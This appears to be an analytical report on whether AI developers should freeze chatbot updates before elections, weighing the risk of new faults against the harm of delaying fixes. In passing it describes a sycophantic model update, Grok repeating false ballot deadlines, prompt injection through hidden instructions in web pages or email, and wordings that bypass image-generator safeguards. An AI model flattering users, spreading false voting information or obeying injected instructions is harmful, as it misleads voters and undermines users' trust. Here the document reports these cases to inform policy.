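Each *x* is a fact about the change, such as the number of lines it alters. Each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimated from past changes, and a positive weight means the risk rises as *x* rises. The result, *p*, lies between 0 and 1. To gate 20% of changes, engineers run the model on the previous three to six months of changes and use the score that 20% of them exceeded as the limit for the freeze. They can make the freeze stricter or looser by moving this limit, without rebuilding the model.

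In the change-level model, the strongest predictor by far was whether the change touched a file that had been part of an earlier outage-causing change. The second strongest was whether it touched core code that many other teams rely on, and the third was how many lines it involved. Oddly, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files looked riskier, probably because engineers give extra attention to code that they expect to fail. The model is useful for prediction, but it is not evidence that fewer reviews make software safer.

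Meta first used the file-level model in a major freeze over three days in July 2023, when it gated 26% of changes. Engineers released 8.8% of all changes by giving a reason from an approved list. They asked managers to release another 1%, and managers approved about a quarter of those requests. The freeze delayed about 17% of changes. Traffic reached record levels, and Meta had no severe outages.

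The main test of the change-level model was a series of freezes that winter, from mid-November to January. The model gated only 16% of changes, and engineers released some of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went out and outages fell by 52%, so outages per released change fell by about two-thirds.

This result is impressive, but it comes from only two winters at one company, and the researchers do not give the number of outages. Meta could have had fewer outages for other reasons, such as better testing. The earlier winter was also unusual, because Meta had just laid off about 11,000 people. Since Meta had freezes in both winters, the comparison is better evidence about selective freezes than about whether a freeze is better than none.

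Stricter gating catches more faults, but some still get through. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar Meta model caught 18.7% of outage-causing changes when it gated the riskiest 5% of changes, 27.9% when it gated 10%, and 84.6% when it gated 50%. A language model that Meta trained on its own past changes did better, catching about 42% when it gated 10%. But even gating 50% of changes, as Meta does at times such as Black Friday, would let through at least a tenth of outage-causing changes.

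Kurup and colleagues tried a similar approach at Prime Video, using 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. Their best model by overall score caught 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. On those averages, engineers would have reviewed about 127 of the 2,980 changes and missed about 32 harmful ones. The researchers had not yet tried the model during a live event. They also tested it on randomly chosen changes. Training it on older changes and testing it on newer ones would have been closer to real use.

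Selective freezes have still spread. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large technology company that used to block all changes during the holiday season and now manages them according to risk. At Meta, a risk score supports about 20 features, including one that determines which changes qualify for automated review, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

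### Larger batches and last-minute rushes

Some engineers think freezes make software less reliable. Charity Majors (2019), a co-founder of the software company Honeycomb, argues that finished changes pile up during a freeze and then go out together. If something breaks, engineers have to search the whole batch for the cause, and the people who wrote the code may have forgotten the details. Majors says the worst outages of her career all came after holiday freezes.

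Suppose that a freeze delays 40 changes and that each has a 5% chance of being faulty, which is Prime Video's failure rate. They will contain two faults on average, whether the company releases them separately or together. But the chance that a single release of all 40 contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The changes can also interfere with one another, and 40 changes make 780 possible pairs. A freeze can therefore make the next release much harder to repair even if it creates no new faults.

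In GitLab's *PCL Language regarding deploys is not clear*, an employee complained that a holiday lock would block all releases until 3 January and that the backlog of changes by then could be "quite massive".

Majors also compares two companies where she worked. At Parse, which restricted deployments on Fridays and around holidays, about a third of deployments set off alerts. At Honeycomb, which sends out each change within 30 minutes of its approval, deployments rarely do, according to charity.wtf's *Deploys*. The companies ran similar services, but Honeycomb had much better monitoring. Parse later became more stable and stopped blocking deployments, but it also improved its monitoring and release process over the same period. Neither comparison shows how much the freezes mattered. Honeycomb sells monitoring tools, so Majors has a commercial interest in the argument.

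Research gives some support to small, frequent releases. The FCA's review linked them to successful changes, according to Out-Law, and advised firms to adopt them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021). Slashdot reported that Google is moving Chrome to a new version every two weeks, partly because smaller releases are easier to debug. But the FCA's finding is a correlation. Good testing lets firms release often, and it may also be the reason they are reliable. A Google Cloud survey report (2025) found that teams using more AI in software development had less stable releases. Its explanation was that more changes cause instability when a team lacks strong testing and fast feedback.

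Rushing out changes before an election freeze is worse than releasing a batch of delayed changes after it. The rush adds hurried work just when people are about to rely on the system, while the batch arrives after most people have voted. The batch could still cause trouble if officials are counting votes or preparing a runoff, so a developer should release the delayed changes gradually.

Rahman and Rigby (2015), in *Release Stabilization on Linux and Chrome*, found such a rush just before the period when developers stop adding features and concentrate on repairs for the next version. It happened even though both projects released new versions on a regular schedule and anyone who missed one could wait for the next. Developers later reversed few of the rushed changes, so the rush may have done little damage. But these projects set aside time for repairs, whereas an AI developer that allowed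 no fixes during its freeze would have the same rush and no chance to repair the changes until the freeze ended.

Freezes can also grow longer. *Safer, Not Later* (blog.glyph.im, 2023) satirises managers who start by banning Friday deployments, then add December, Thanksgiving and Diwali, until nobody may deploy after 10 October. An AI company with users in many countries could face similar pressure to extend its freezes, since there is nearly always an election somewhere.

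In *On Friday Deploys* (2025), Majors accepts that freezes are probably sensible for teams that cannot usually find problems in new code before their customers do, though she considers them a workaround for poor monitoring. To limit the damage from a freeze, she suggests that companies also stop engineers from adding finished changes to the shared code, so that no batch of unreleased changes builds up there. She also suggests running the release process every day or two without new code, because frequent restarts can hide slow faults, such as memory leaks, that could surface if the restarts stopped.

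### Why AI faults are harder to catch

By Majors' test, AI developers have a stronger case for a freeze than most software companies. When ordinary software breaks, it often crashes, slows down or returns an error, which automatic monitors can detect. There are exceptions, such as the faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012. But a chatbot that starts giving biased or outdated answers still responds quickly and in good English, so those monitors don't detect the problem.

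*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
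| Average time to limit the damage, in units that hide the real figures | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft therefore took about 70% longer to bring an AI incident under control. In 14.5% of the most serious AI incidents, the model ran but gave poor or inappropriate output. Users often had to report these failures. Part of the gap may have arisen because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. Monitoring may well have improved since 2024, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all of ChatGPT's users before OpenAI recognised the problem.

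Slow detection also affects when a freeze should start. If a developer needs several days to notice a change in behaviour, it won't find a fault released the day before the freeze until the freeze is under way. The last changes should go out early enough for the developer to find and fix any faults before the window opens.

Staged rollouts, the usual alternative to freezes, may also work less well for chatbots. Microsoft releases most Azure changes to a few regions first and waits between stages, so that it can see how they perform with office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening. If a chatbot update goes through this process in August, users will ask it few of the questions that people ask the night before an election. The developer has to write those questions itself and check the answers, as well as watch for errors.

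Meta's risk models would be hard to copy too, because they are trained on a long record of outages and the changes that caused them. An AI developer may have no similar record for subtle changes in behaviour, because many of them go unnoticed or are never traced to a cause. The number of lines changed would also be a poor guide to risk. One new sentence in a system prompt can affect every answer, while a long addition about spreadsheets may affect very few. Even in ordinary software, Kurup and colleagues found that the size of a change predicted incidents much less well than the complexity of the code.

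A system prompt is more like a configuration setting, which engineers can change across a whole service at once. Maurer describes fast configuration changes as one of three easy ways to cause an incident at Facebook. Facebook responded by checking settings automatically for mistakes, trying them on a few servers first and making them easy to reverse. The last two methods suit system prompts well. Automatic checks are less useful because they can find a misspelled setting but not a grammatical sentence that makes a chatbot favour one candidate.

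Large software companies handle thousands of changes a day, so they need a model to identify which ones deserve attention. A chatbot's system prompt and safety filters probably change much less often, so during a campaign an AI developer could have two people review every edit to them, and could test the chatbot on a fixed set of election questions before and after each edit.

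## What it costs to hold back fixes

A freeze leaves existing faults in a running system until the freeze ends, unless the developer allows an exception for the repair. Careful review makes new faults less likely but doesn't fix the existing ones. The harm from waiting depends on what is broken.

### Five kinds of fix

| Fix | How the harm grows while the developer waits |
|---|---|
| Correcting false voting information | Steadily, then faster as more people ask near the vote |
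| Restoring a bypassed safeguard | Slowly until people share the trick, then quickly |
| Closing a security hole | Hardly at all until an attacker finds it, then perhaps severely within hours |
| Removing biased or manipulative behaviour | A little with each conversation, with late conversations mattering most |
| Releasing a model that makes fewer errors | Steadily, by the number of errors the new model would have avoided |

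The estimate based on Pew's survey is that one popular chatbot gets about 150,000 questions a day about registration, polling places or postal voting. If one answer in 20 were wrong, the chatbot would mislead about 7,700 people a day, or 108,000 over a two-week freeze. The harm can also stop early, because a wrong registration deadline can't keep anyone else from voting once registration has closed.

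A bypassed safeguard is different because its output can remain after the fault is fixed. Suppose somebody finds a wording that makes an image generator produce a realistic picture of a candidate being arrested. The developer can block the wording later, but the pictures stay online. The Brennan Center found flaws in such safeguards in October 2026, when a month-long freeze before the midterms would already have begun.

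Biased behaviour may last longest, because users rarely notice or report it. It is also the hardest fault to fix quickly. An engineer can check a corrected polling date against an official list in a minute, but an edit meant to remove a slant towards one party may introduce a slant towards the other.

The case for releasing a better model quickly is weaker, though not trivial. On the same assumptions, cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% would mean about 1,500 fewer people get a wrong answer each day, or 21,500 over two weeks. But that gain depends on the new model performing as well with voters as it did in tests.

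### Grok's wrong ballot deadlines

Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, a false answer from Grok was circulating that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Ohio. All nine still had time to change the candidates for president and vice-president. Anyone who believed Grok would have thought the Democrats could not put a replacement on the ballot there.

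In a letter of 5 August, five states' chief election officials complained to Elon Musk about an answer that Grok had kept repeating until 31 July (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer, but people copied the answer into posts that reached millions. The officials wanted Grok to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, as ChatGPT already did.

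*Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that by 26 August, Grok was linking to Vote.gov, a federal website, before answering election questions. The officials welcomed the change and called Vote.gov trustworthy. The change did not seem to address Grok's fake images of candidates, which users were still posting in large numbers.

The correction came 97 days before the vote, and the link was reported 71 days before it. A freeze of a week or a month would have blocked neither. A 90-day freeze, the length of South Korea's deepfake ban, would have begun on 7 August and blocked the link. A 120-day freeze, the length of California's window, would have blocked the correction too.

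Even a short freeze triggered by a sudden event could have done damage. Biden's withdrawal on 21 July might have prompted a developer to halt all changes. A strict two-week halt from that day would have kept the false answer in place until 4 August, four days longer than it actually lasted.

The ten-day delay shows how long a known error can last even when the company is free to fix it. Nothing suggests that a freeze caused the delay. If the same error had appeared on 26 October and lasted as long, Grok would still have been repeating it on polling day. A link to an official source, like ChatGPT's, would at least have let users check the answer.

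### Why voting machines are slow to patch

Election offices face a similar conflict with their own equipment. The US Election Assistance Commission tests and certifies voting systems against federal guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary, and states and localities choose which systems to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*. Many states still require some form of federal testing or certification.

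A voting system's certificate covers a particular version, including its code and documentation. If the manufacturer patches a security hole, the machine no longer runs exactly the software that the laboratory tested. The patch may be harmless, but someone has to confirm that it hasn't affected how the machine reads or counts ballots.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has a shorter process for minor changes. A laboratory must review and endorse the change, and the commission must then approve it. Any larger change counts as a modification and must go through testing (*Engineering Change Orders*, 2025).

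Until 2019 manufacturers used the shorter route mainly for hardware. New software often meant a new version of the system, and the commission treated any change that needed laboratory testing as a modification. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *NOC 19-01* (2019) opened the route to small software changes, citing "a rapidly evolving cybersecurity threat environment" and changing local requirements. To qualify, a software change should:

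- update a discrete component without affecting the system's overall functionality;
- leave the counting logic and accuracy alone;
- not harm security, accessibility or ease of use;
- need less than about 100 hours of laboratory review and testing.

When a manufacturer wants to make a minor change to a voting system, it explains why the change is necessary, the test laboratory makes its own judgement, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission can overrule both. The programme description that comes with the commission's *EAC Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) gives security patches as an example of these minor changes.

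The approval itself can be quick. The manufacturer Hart InterCivic submitted a minor change on 7 July 2026 and had approval on 15 July, according to the notice *HRT-01764* (spumphrey, 2026). But that change dealt with a discontinued item, so it is weak evidence about how long a security patch would take to approve.

In July 2019 the Associated Press found that the vast majority of 10,000 US election jurisdictions were using Windows 7 or an older operating system to prepare ballots, program machines or count votes. Microsoft was due to end normal support for Windows 7 in January 2020. It later promised free security updates for certified voting systems through the 2020 election, but election offices still needed approved versions and staff to install them.

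In June 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in a Dominion touchscreen voting machine that Georgia used. The Election Assistance Commission certified updated Dominion software in March 2023, but Georgia chose not to install it until after the November 2024 election, because updating tens of thousands of pieces of equipment would take a long time and could cause new problems. CISA had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election, but critics objected that the state was leaving publicly known weaknesses in place through a presidential vote.

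AI could make these choices more frequent. OpenAI has offered registered voting-machine manufacturers and state election authorities free access to its models for cyber defence, to help them find flaws. A manufacturer that found a flaw on 20 October 2026 would have had 14 days before the midterms. Even an approval as fast as Hart's would have left six days to write the patch and install it in every affected county.

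Delaying a fix is easier to justify for a voting machine than for a chatbot. Voting machines are normally kept off the internet, so an attacker usually needs physical access, and officials can check most results against paper ballots. Anyone can reach a chatbot, and there is no paper record of what it should have told a voter. But an AI developer could borrow the commission's rule about counting logic and require full testing for any edit that affects how a chatbot compares candidates.

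### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Leaving a known security hole open became riskier in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software built for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The main change was that attackers found old mistakes faster and more thoroughly.

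Software companies were also finding far more flaws. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). When he spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers used.

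Estimates of how long defenders have differ a great deal, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average time from a patch's release to first attack | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

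The average from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, is negative because attacks typically began a week before a patch existed (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The earlier figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that spies used in secret for months can sharply lower an average like Mandiant's. VulnCheck's median is less sensitive to such cases, and it counts from the day a flaw enters the public catalogue.

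VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, 14 were exploited, a rate no higher than for other flaws. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years. Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has so far been "real but modest".

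Delaying most patches for a two-week freeze would do no harm, but delaying a few could do a great deal, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones. US guidance recommends that federal agencies fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. A two-week freeze without exceptions would last 11 days longer than that.

Many organisations already take months to fix security flaws. The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws known to be under attack take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). A two-week freeze would add about 16% to that wait, but it would multiply the wait many times over for an AI developer that can usually repair a hosted chatbot within a day.

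A two-week freeze before the 2026 midterms would have blocked urgent patches for PHP, a language that runs many websites. Security companies saw the first attempts to exploit the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell on 17 October. The project released patches four days later, and mass attacks began soon afterwards, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, also reported that sample attack code was already appearing. The freeze would have started on 20 October, one day before the patches, so organisations that kept to it would have been unable to install them during two weeks of attacks.

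Keeping a fix secret until the freeze ends is not a safe alternative. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw from little more than a rough idea of what it was. If a developer announced that it would repair its chatbot's email tool on 4 November, attackers would know where to look, and even an internal rumour might be enough.

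A carefully written freeze would still allow some security repairs. For example, patching the server that runs a chatbot need not change the chatbot's instructions, filters, tools or features. Repairs for prompt injection are harder to exempt because they usually change a filter, a tool or the model, all of which a freeze would cover. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the AI system follows them as if they came from the user.

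Attackers already exploit flaws in AI products. Garrity identified 28 such flaws in the first half of 2026. Intruders who attacked LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, collected login credentials, probably including some for OpenAI and Claude. An intruder with a campaign's or election office's credentials might read its work or send requests in its name.

### When urgent patches cause outages

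Outages that same autumn also gave people reason to fear hurried repairs. On Tuesday 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information was offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was not a cyberattack. Asked about a series of outages that week, he said many organisations were patching old systems and that "there are things like this that happen" when they take systems down and bring them back (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*).

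CBS News reported in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* that Clayton and other sources linked the agency's outage to the patching of flaws in PHP. It is not clear that these were the PHP2Shell flaws. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November. The NSA described the cause as "scheduled routine maintenance", which doesn't suggest a rush. Senator Mark Warner did stress urgency, saying that AI was finding weaknesses so quickly that organisations felt pressure to patch them immediately and often all at once.

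The other outages that week are weaker evidence against fast patching. Apple's App Store and music service failed after an internal update, but Toropin and Tucker don't say whether it was a security fix. They say an overloaded system caused the nationwide halt to US flights on 13 November.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update containing new rules for detecting attacks, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand. The company had not used a staged rollout for this type of update. If it had sent the file to a small group first, most of those computers would have kept working.

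An AI developer could roll out a security fix in stages over an hour or two during an election, a much shorter delay than a two-week freeze. It would still need to test the fix on its election questions first, because such a short rollout might not reveal that a new filter blocks one in 50 legitimate voting questions.

### Whether an older model is safer

The version already in use may be less safe than supporters of a freeze often assume, because it may have worse safeguards or older information than the update. Its advantage is that its faults are more familiar and the developer has had time to work around some of them.

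A model's training data stops at a certain date, so it doesn't cover who entered or left a race afterwards. Web search can fill the gap if the model uses it. In Anthropic's April tests, Opus 4.7, the newer of the two models, searched slightly less often than Sonnet 4.6 but did better in simulated influence operations. The two belong to different product lines, so their age may not explain either difference.

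Other comparisons are also mixed. The newer GPT-4o was less accurate when told to persuade, and Meta AI lost its block on Brazilian election questions around the time it got a new model, but DeepSeek's chatbot ranked candidates half as often in May as in March. The only way to find out whether a newer model is better or worse is to test it and the older one on the same questions.

Such a test has to be large to detect small differences. Suppose that the old model gets a share *p*₁ of its answers wrong and the new one *p*₂, on *n* questions each. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between them tends to vary by chance, is approximately:

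standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 600 questions and error rates of 5% and 4%, the old model would make about 30 mistakes and the new one about 24. The gap is one percentage point, but the standard error is 1.2 points, so luck could easily explain it. The developer would need about 3,400 questions for a one-point gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce that number.

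A chatbot can answer 3,400 questions in an afternoon, though checking the answers takes longer. A developer that tested its chatbot versions this way in September could choose which one to keep for the election, and would have a list of its errors to correct before the freeze began.

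## When waiting is worth more than shipping

A developer that finishes an update shortly before an election can ship it immediately or hold it until after the vote. A simple model can help compare the downsides of the two choices.

### The rule

The model has six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the change carries a serious fault.
- *D* is the number of days the developer takes to find the fault and reverse it.
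- *C* is the number of further days a correction takes to reach people.
- *T* is the number of days left before the event.
- *L* is the loss if the fault is still at work when the event happens.
- *b* is the daily benefit of the change, in the same unit as *L*.

Shipping today causes the loss only if the change is faulty and *D* + *C* turns out longer than *T*. The expected loss is therefore *p* × P(*D* + *C* > *T*) × *L*, where P means "the probability that". Waiting until the event is over costs *b* × *T*. Waiting is the better choice when the second figure is smaller than the first, or, after dividing both by *T*, when

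*b* < *p* × P(*D* + *C* > *T*) × *L* / *T*

The right-hand side is the break-even benefit. It rises as the event approaches, so once waiting becomes the better choice, it stays better until the event, and a freeze needs only one start date. Unless the developer learns something overnight, it can also ignore the dates between today and the event, because shipping tomorrow instead of today loses a day's benefit and leaves one less day to catch a fault.

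The model assumes that the loss is all or nothing, that the benefit is the same every day, and that the chance of a fault does not change while the developer waits. It leaves out any harm a fault does earlier in the campaign. It also leaves out the rush before a freeze and the batch of delayed changes after it, both of which count against freezing.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. The unit of harm is one voter who acts on a wrong answer. Suppose *p* is 0.02, *L* is 10,000, and *D* + *C* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 days. A live fault then has the same chance of ending each day, however long it has lasted, and P(*D* + *C* > *T*) = e^(−*T*/4). Four days is a plausible average, since OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update about five days after first releasing it.

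| Days before the vote | Chance that a fault would still be live | Expected loss from shipping | Waiting pays if the daily benefit is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 156 | 156 |
| 3 | 47% | 94 | 31 |
| 7 | 17% | 35 | 5 |
| 14 | 3% | 6 | 0.4 |
| 28 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.01 |

A week before the vote, the developer should hold back an update if it would help fewer than about five voters a day. Two weeks before, it should hold one back only if it would help fewer than one voter every two days. The threshold drops quickly as the time before the vote increases, because a longer wait gives up more days of benefit and a fault is much less likely to last until the vote.

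Faster repair and correction shorten the period before a vote when waiting is better than shipping. For an update with a daily benefit of 5, that period is 7 days if repair and correction take 4 days on average, 4.4 days if they take 2, and 2.7 days if they take one. Rolling back the update is usually quick, so most of the time that could be saved is in noticing the fault and reaching the people it misled.

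Two complications make the window longer. First, some faults are much harder to notice than others. Suppose that 80% of faults last 2 days on average and the other 20% last 12. The overall average is still 4 days, but the chance that a fault survives for two weeks rises from 3% to 6%, and the chance that it survives for four weeks rises from 0.1% to 2%.

The other is early voting. If half the electorate votes at a steady rate over the 14 days before polling day and the other half votes on the day itself, an update released at the start of that period reaches some voters almost immediately. Under the original assumptions about repairs, the expected loss from shipping 14 days before polling day is about 31 instead of 6. A developer in a country with many early voters should therefore count back from the start of voting as well as from polling day.

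### When the change is a fix

If the change is a fix, waiting also leaves an existing harm in place. Let *H* be the number of voters whom the fix would still protect before the event is over. The developer should ship when

*H* + *b* × *T* > *p* × P(*D* + *C* > *T*) × *L*

The right-hand side is at most *p* × *L*, because no probability exceeds 1. In the example that limit is 200, so a fix that would protect more than 200 voters should go out even on the last evening.

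The same reasoning favours shipping some ordinary improvements. On the earlier estimate, if a popular chatbot's error rate on voting questions fell from 5% to 4%, about 1,500 fewer people a day would get a wrong answer. If one in seven of those people would have acted on the wrong answer, one day's gain would exceed the greatest possible risk in the example. The developer would need good evidence that the improvement was real, but with that evidence it should not freeze the change.

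Freezing makes the most sense for changes that do little for voters, such as a new voice or a better coding tool. Those changes still benefit other people, but the model can include that benefit only if somebody makes a value judgment about how many hours of a programmer's time are worth one lost vote.

Rushed work can reverse the rule again. Suppose a repair on the day before the vote would protect 400 voters. If it has a 2% chance of causing a serious new fault, the expected loss from shipping it is 156 voters, so the developer should ship it. If rushing raises that chance above about 5%, the expected loss exceeds 400 and the developer should leave the old fault alone. Adding a link to an official voting website probably carries a risk well under that limit, but rewriting the instructions on comparing candidates might not.

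### Releasing to a few users first

A staged rollout limits how many people encounter a fault. Releasing the update to 1% of users a week before the vote cuts the expected loss from 35 to 0.35, but it cuts the benefit by the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether shipping is better than waiting. A small release has an advantage only if the developer learns enough from it to stop a faulty change before everyone else gets it.

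Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, offers a simple way to measure that learning. In his model, the chance of discovering that an AI system is harmful equals the share of society that has adopted it, *x*. If no harm appears, the probability of a fault falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *x*) / (*p*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 2%, an uneventful release to 1% of users lowers the probability only to 1.98%, while an uneventful release to half of them lowers it to about 1%.

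Gans was modelling society's adoption of AI as a whole, and the developer of a large chatbot can learn about faults faster than this. In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users was 5 million people, enough to reveal a common fault quickly if the developer is looking for it. Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose an update makes a chatbot give the wrong deadline for one state with 3% of the country's voters, and one in 1,000 misled users reports it. If the chatbot gets 150,000 voting questions a day, a full release produces 4,500 wrong answers a day and almost certainly a report on the first day. A release to 1% of users produces 45 wrong answers a day and a 4% chance of a report.

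After three days at 1%, there is still an 87% chance that nobody has reported anything. In that case, the developer would probably release the update to everyone, three days closer to the vote. For this kind of fault, asking the new version about every state's deadline before release is faster and safer than waiting for users to complain.

### What a developer learns by waiting

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the related problem of when to make an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both found that planners who rely on average outcomes will make irreversible choices too readily, because they overlook the value of deciding later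 with better information. Arrow and Fisher called this value the quasi-option value.

A simplified version of the two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows where the value of waiting comes from. Suppose that developing a forest will be worth either 10 or −8 in the second period, with equal probability. The average is 1, so a planner who will learn nothing more should develop. A planner who can wait to find out will develop only in the good case, which is worth 5 on average. The difference, 4, is the quasi-option value. The planner should still develop at once if the first period's profit exceeds 4. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) reaches a similar rule for businesses, which should invest only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain.

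If the developer learns nothing by waiting, the quasi-option value is zero. A deployment freeze can still be worthwhile, because it delays the release until after the date when a fault would do the most harm. Learning during the freeze adds to its value, by an amount that depends on how the developer uses the time.

Testing also has to be quick if the developer plans to ship before the vote. Suppose it has an update ready 14 days ahead and spends four days on a test that catches half of all serious faults. The chance of a fault halves, but the chance that a remaining fault survives until polling day rises from 3% to 8%, so the expected loss rises from 6 to about 8. In this example, the test lowers the expected loss only if it takes less than 2.8 days. If it takes longer, the developer should start it earlier or ship after the vote.

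Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that people can get without going ahead from information they can get only by going ahead. In the second case, they add, it matters how much development is needed to get it. During a freeze nobody uses the new version, so the developer learns nothing from its users. But it can hire testers, and it can run the new version on questions that people have just put to the old one, without showing anybody the answers. This would let it test the new version on real questions from the last week before an election, though it would need to protect users' privacy.

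Delaying a launch is not enough if the tests don't measure the problem. None of OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so running them for another two weeks would probably have taught the company little. A new test for sycophancy might have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

Economists who study AI also disagree about whether people must use a technology to learn its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. Gans replies that this result depends on people being able to learn about the risks without using the technology. If harms appear only in real use, faster adoption can be better, especially when people can reverse it. For a chatbot update, this argument weakens as an election approaches, because the developer can undo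 most of the harm before anyone votes if it ships in August, but almost none if it ships on the last evening.

### Romania's repeated election

The loss *L* is large partly because an election is hard to redo. But Romania redid its 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November with 22.9% of the vote, and the Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign, and on 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

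The Constitutional Court found that hidden use of digital technologies and AI, helped by social media algorithms, had given one candidate an unfair advantage. His campaign material lacked the labels required by law. Dobrescu (2025) notes in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* that the candidate had also reported a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence reports.

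| | Annulled election | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 24 November 2024 | 4 May 2025 |
| Finalists | Călin Georgescu and Elena Lasconi | George Simion and Nicușor Dan |
| Runoff | Due on 8 December, cancelled after voting abroad had begun | 18 May, won by Dan with 53.6% |
| Cost | €147 million | €161 million |

The cost figures come from the head of Romania's electoral authority, quoted in Ionescu's *Organizing parliamentary elections cost 120 million euro* (2026). The runoff took place 161 days late, and neither of the original finalists was in it. Election officials had rejected two would-be candidates, including Georgescu. *Romania Repeat Presidential Election* (2025), by ODIHR, the election observers of the European security organisation OSCE, criticised the officials for relying on earlier court rulings instead of explicit legal provisions. The rerun gave Romania an elected president,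 but voters could no longer make the choice they would have made on 8 December.

The dispute has lasted much longer than the delay. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint, largely because the right to free elections he relied on covers legislatures, not a presidency like Romania's. The court did not decide whether the annulment was justified. In August 2026, Romania's High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu and 21 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order to begin (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*).

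Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) argues that Romania still lacks a full official explanation and that trust in its institutions has eroded. Simina Tănăsescu, the Constitutional Court's president, says the decision to annul the 2024 election drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). Augustin Zegrean, one of her predecessors, calls the annulment a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*).

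Other reruns have gone more smoothly. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the 2016 presidential runoff over the handling of postal votes and the early release of results to the media, and the same candidate won the rerun that December.

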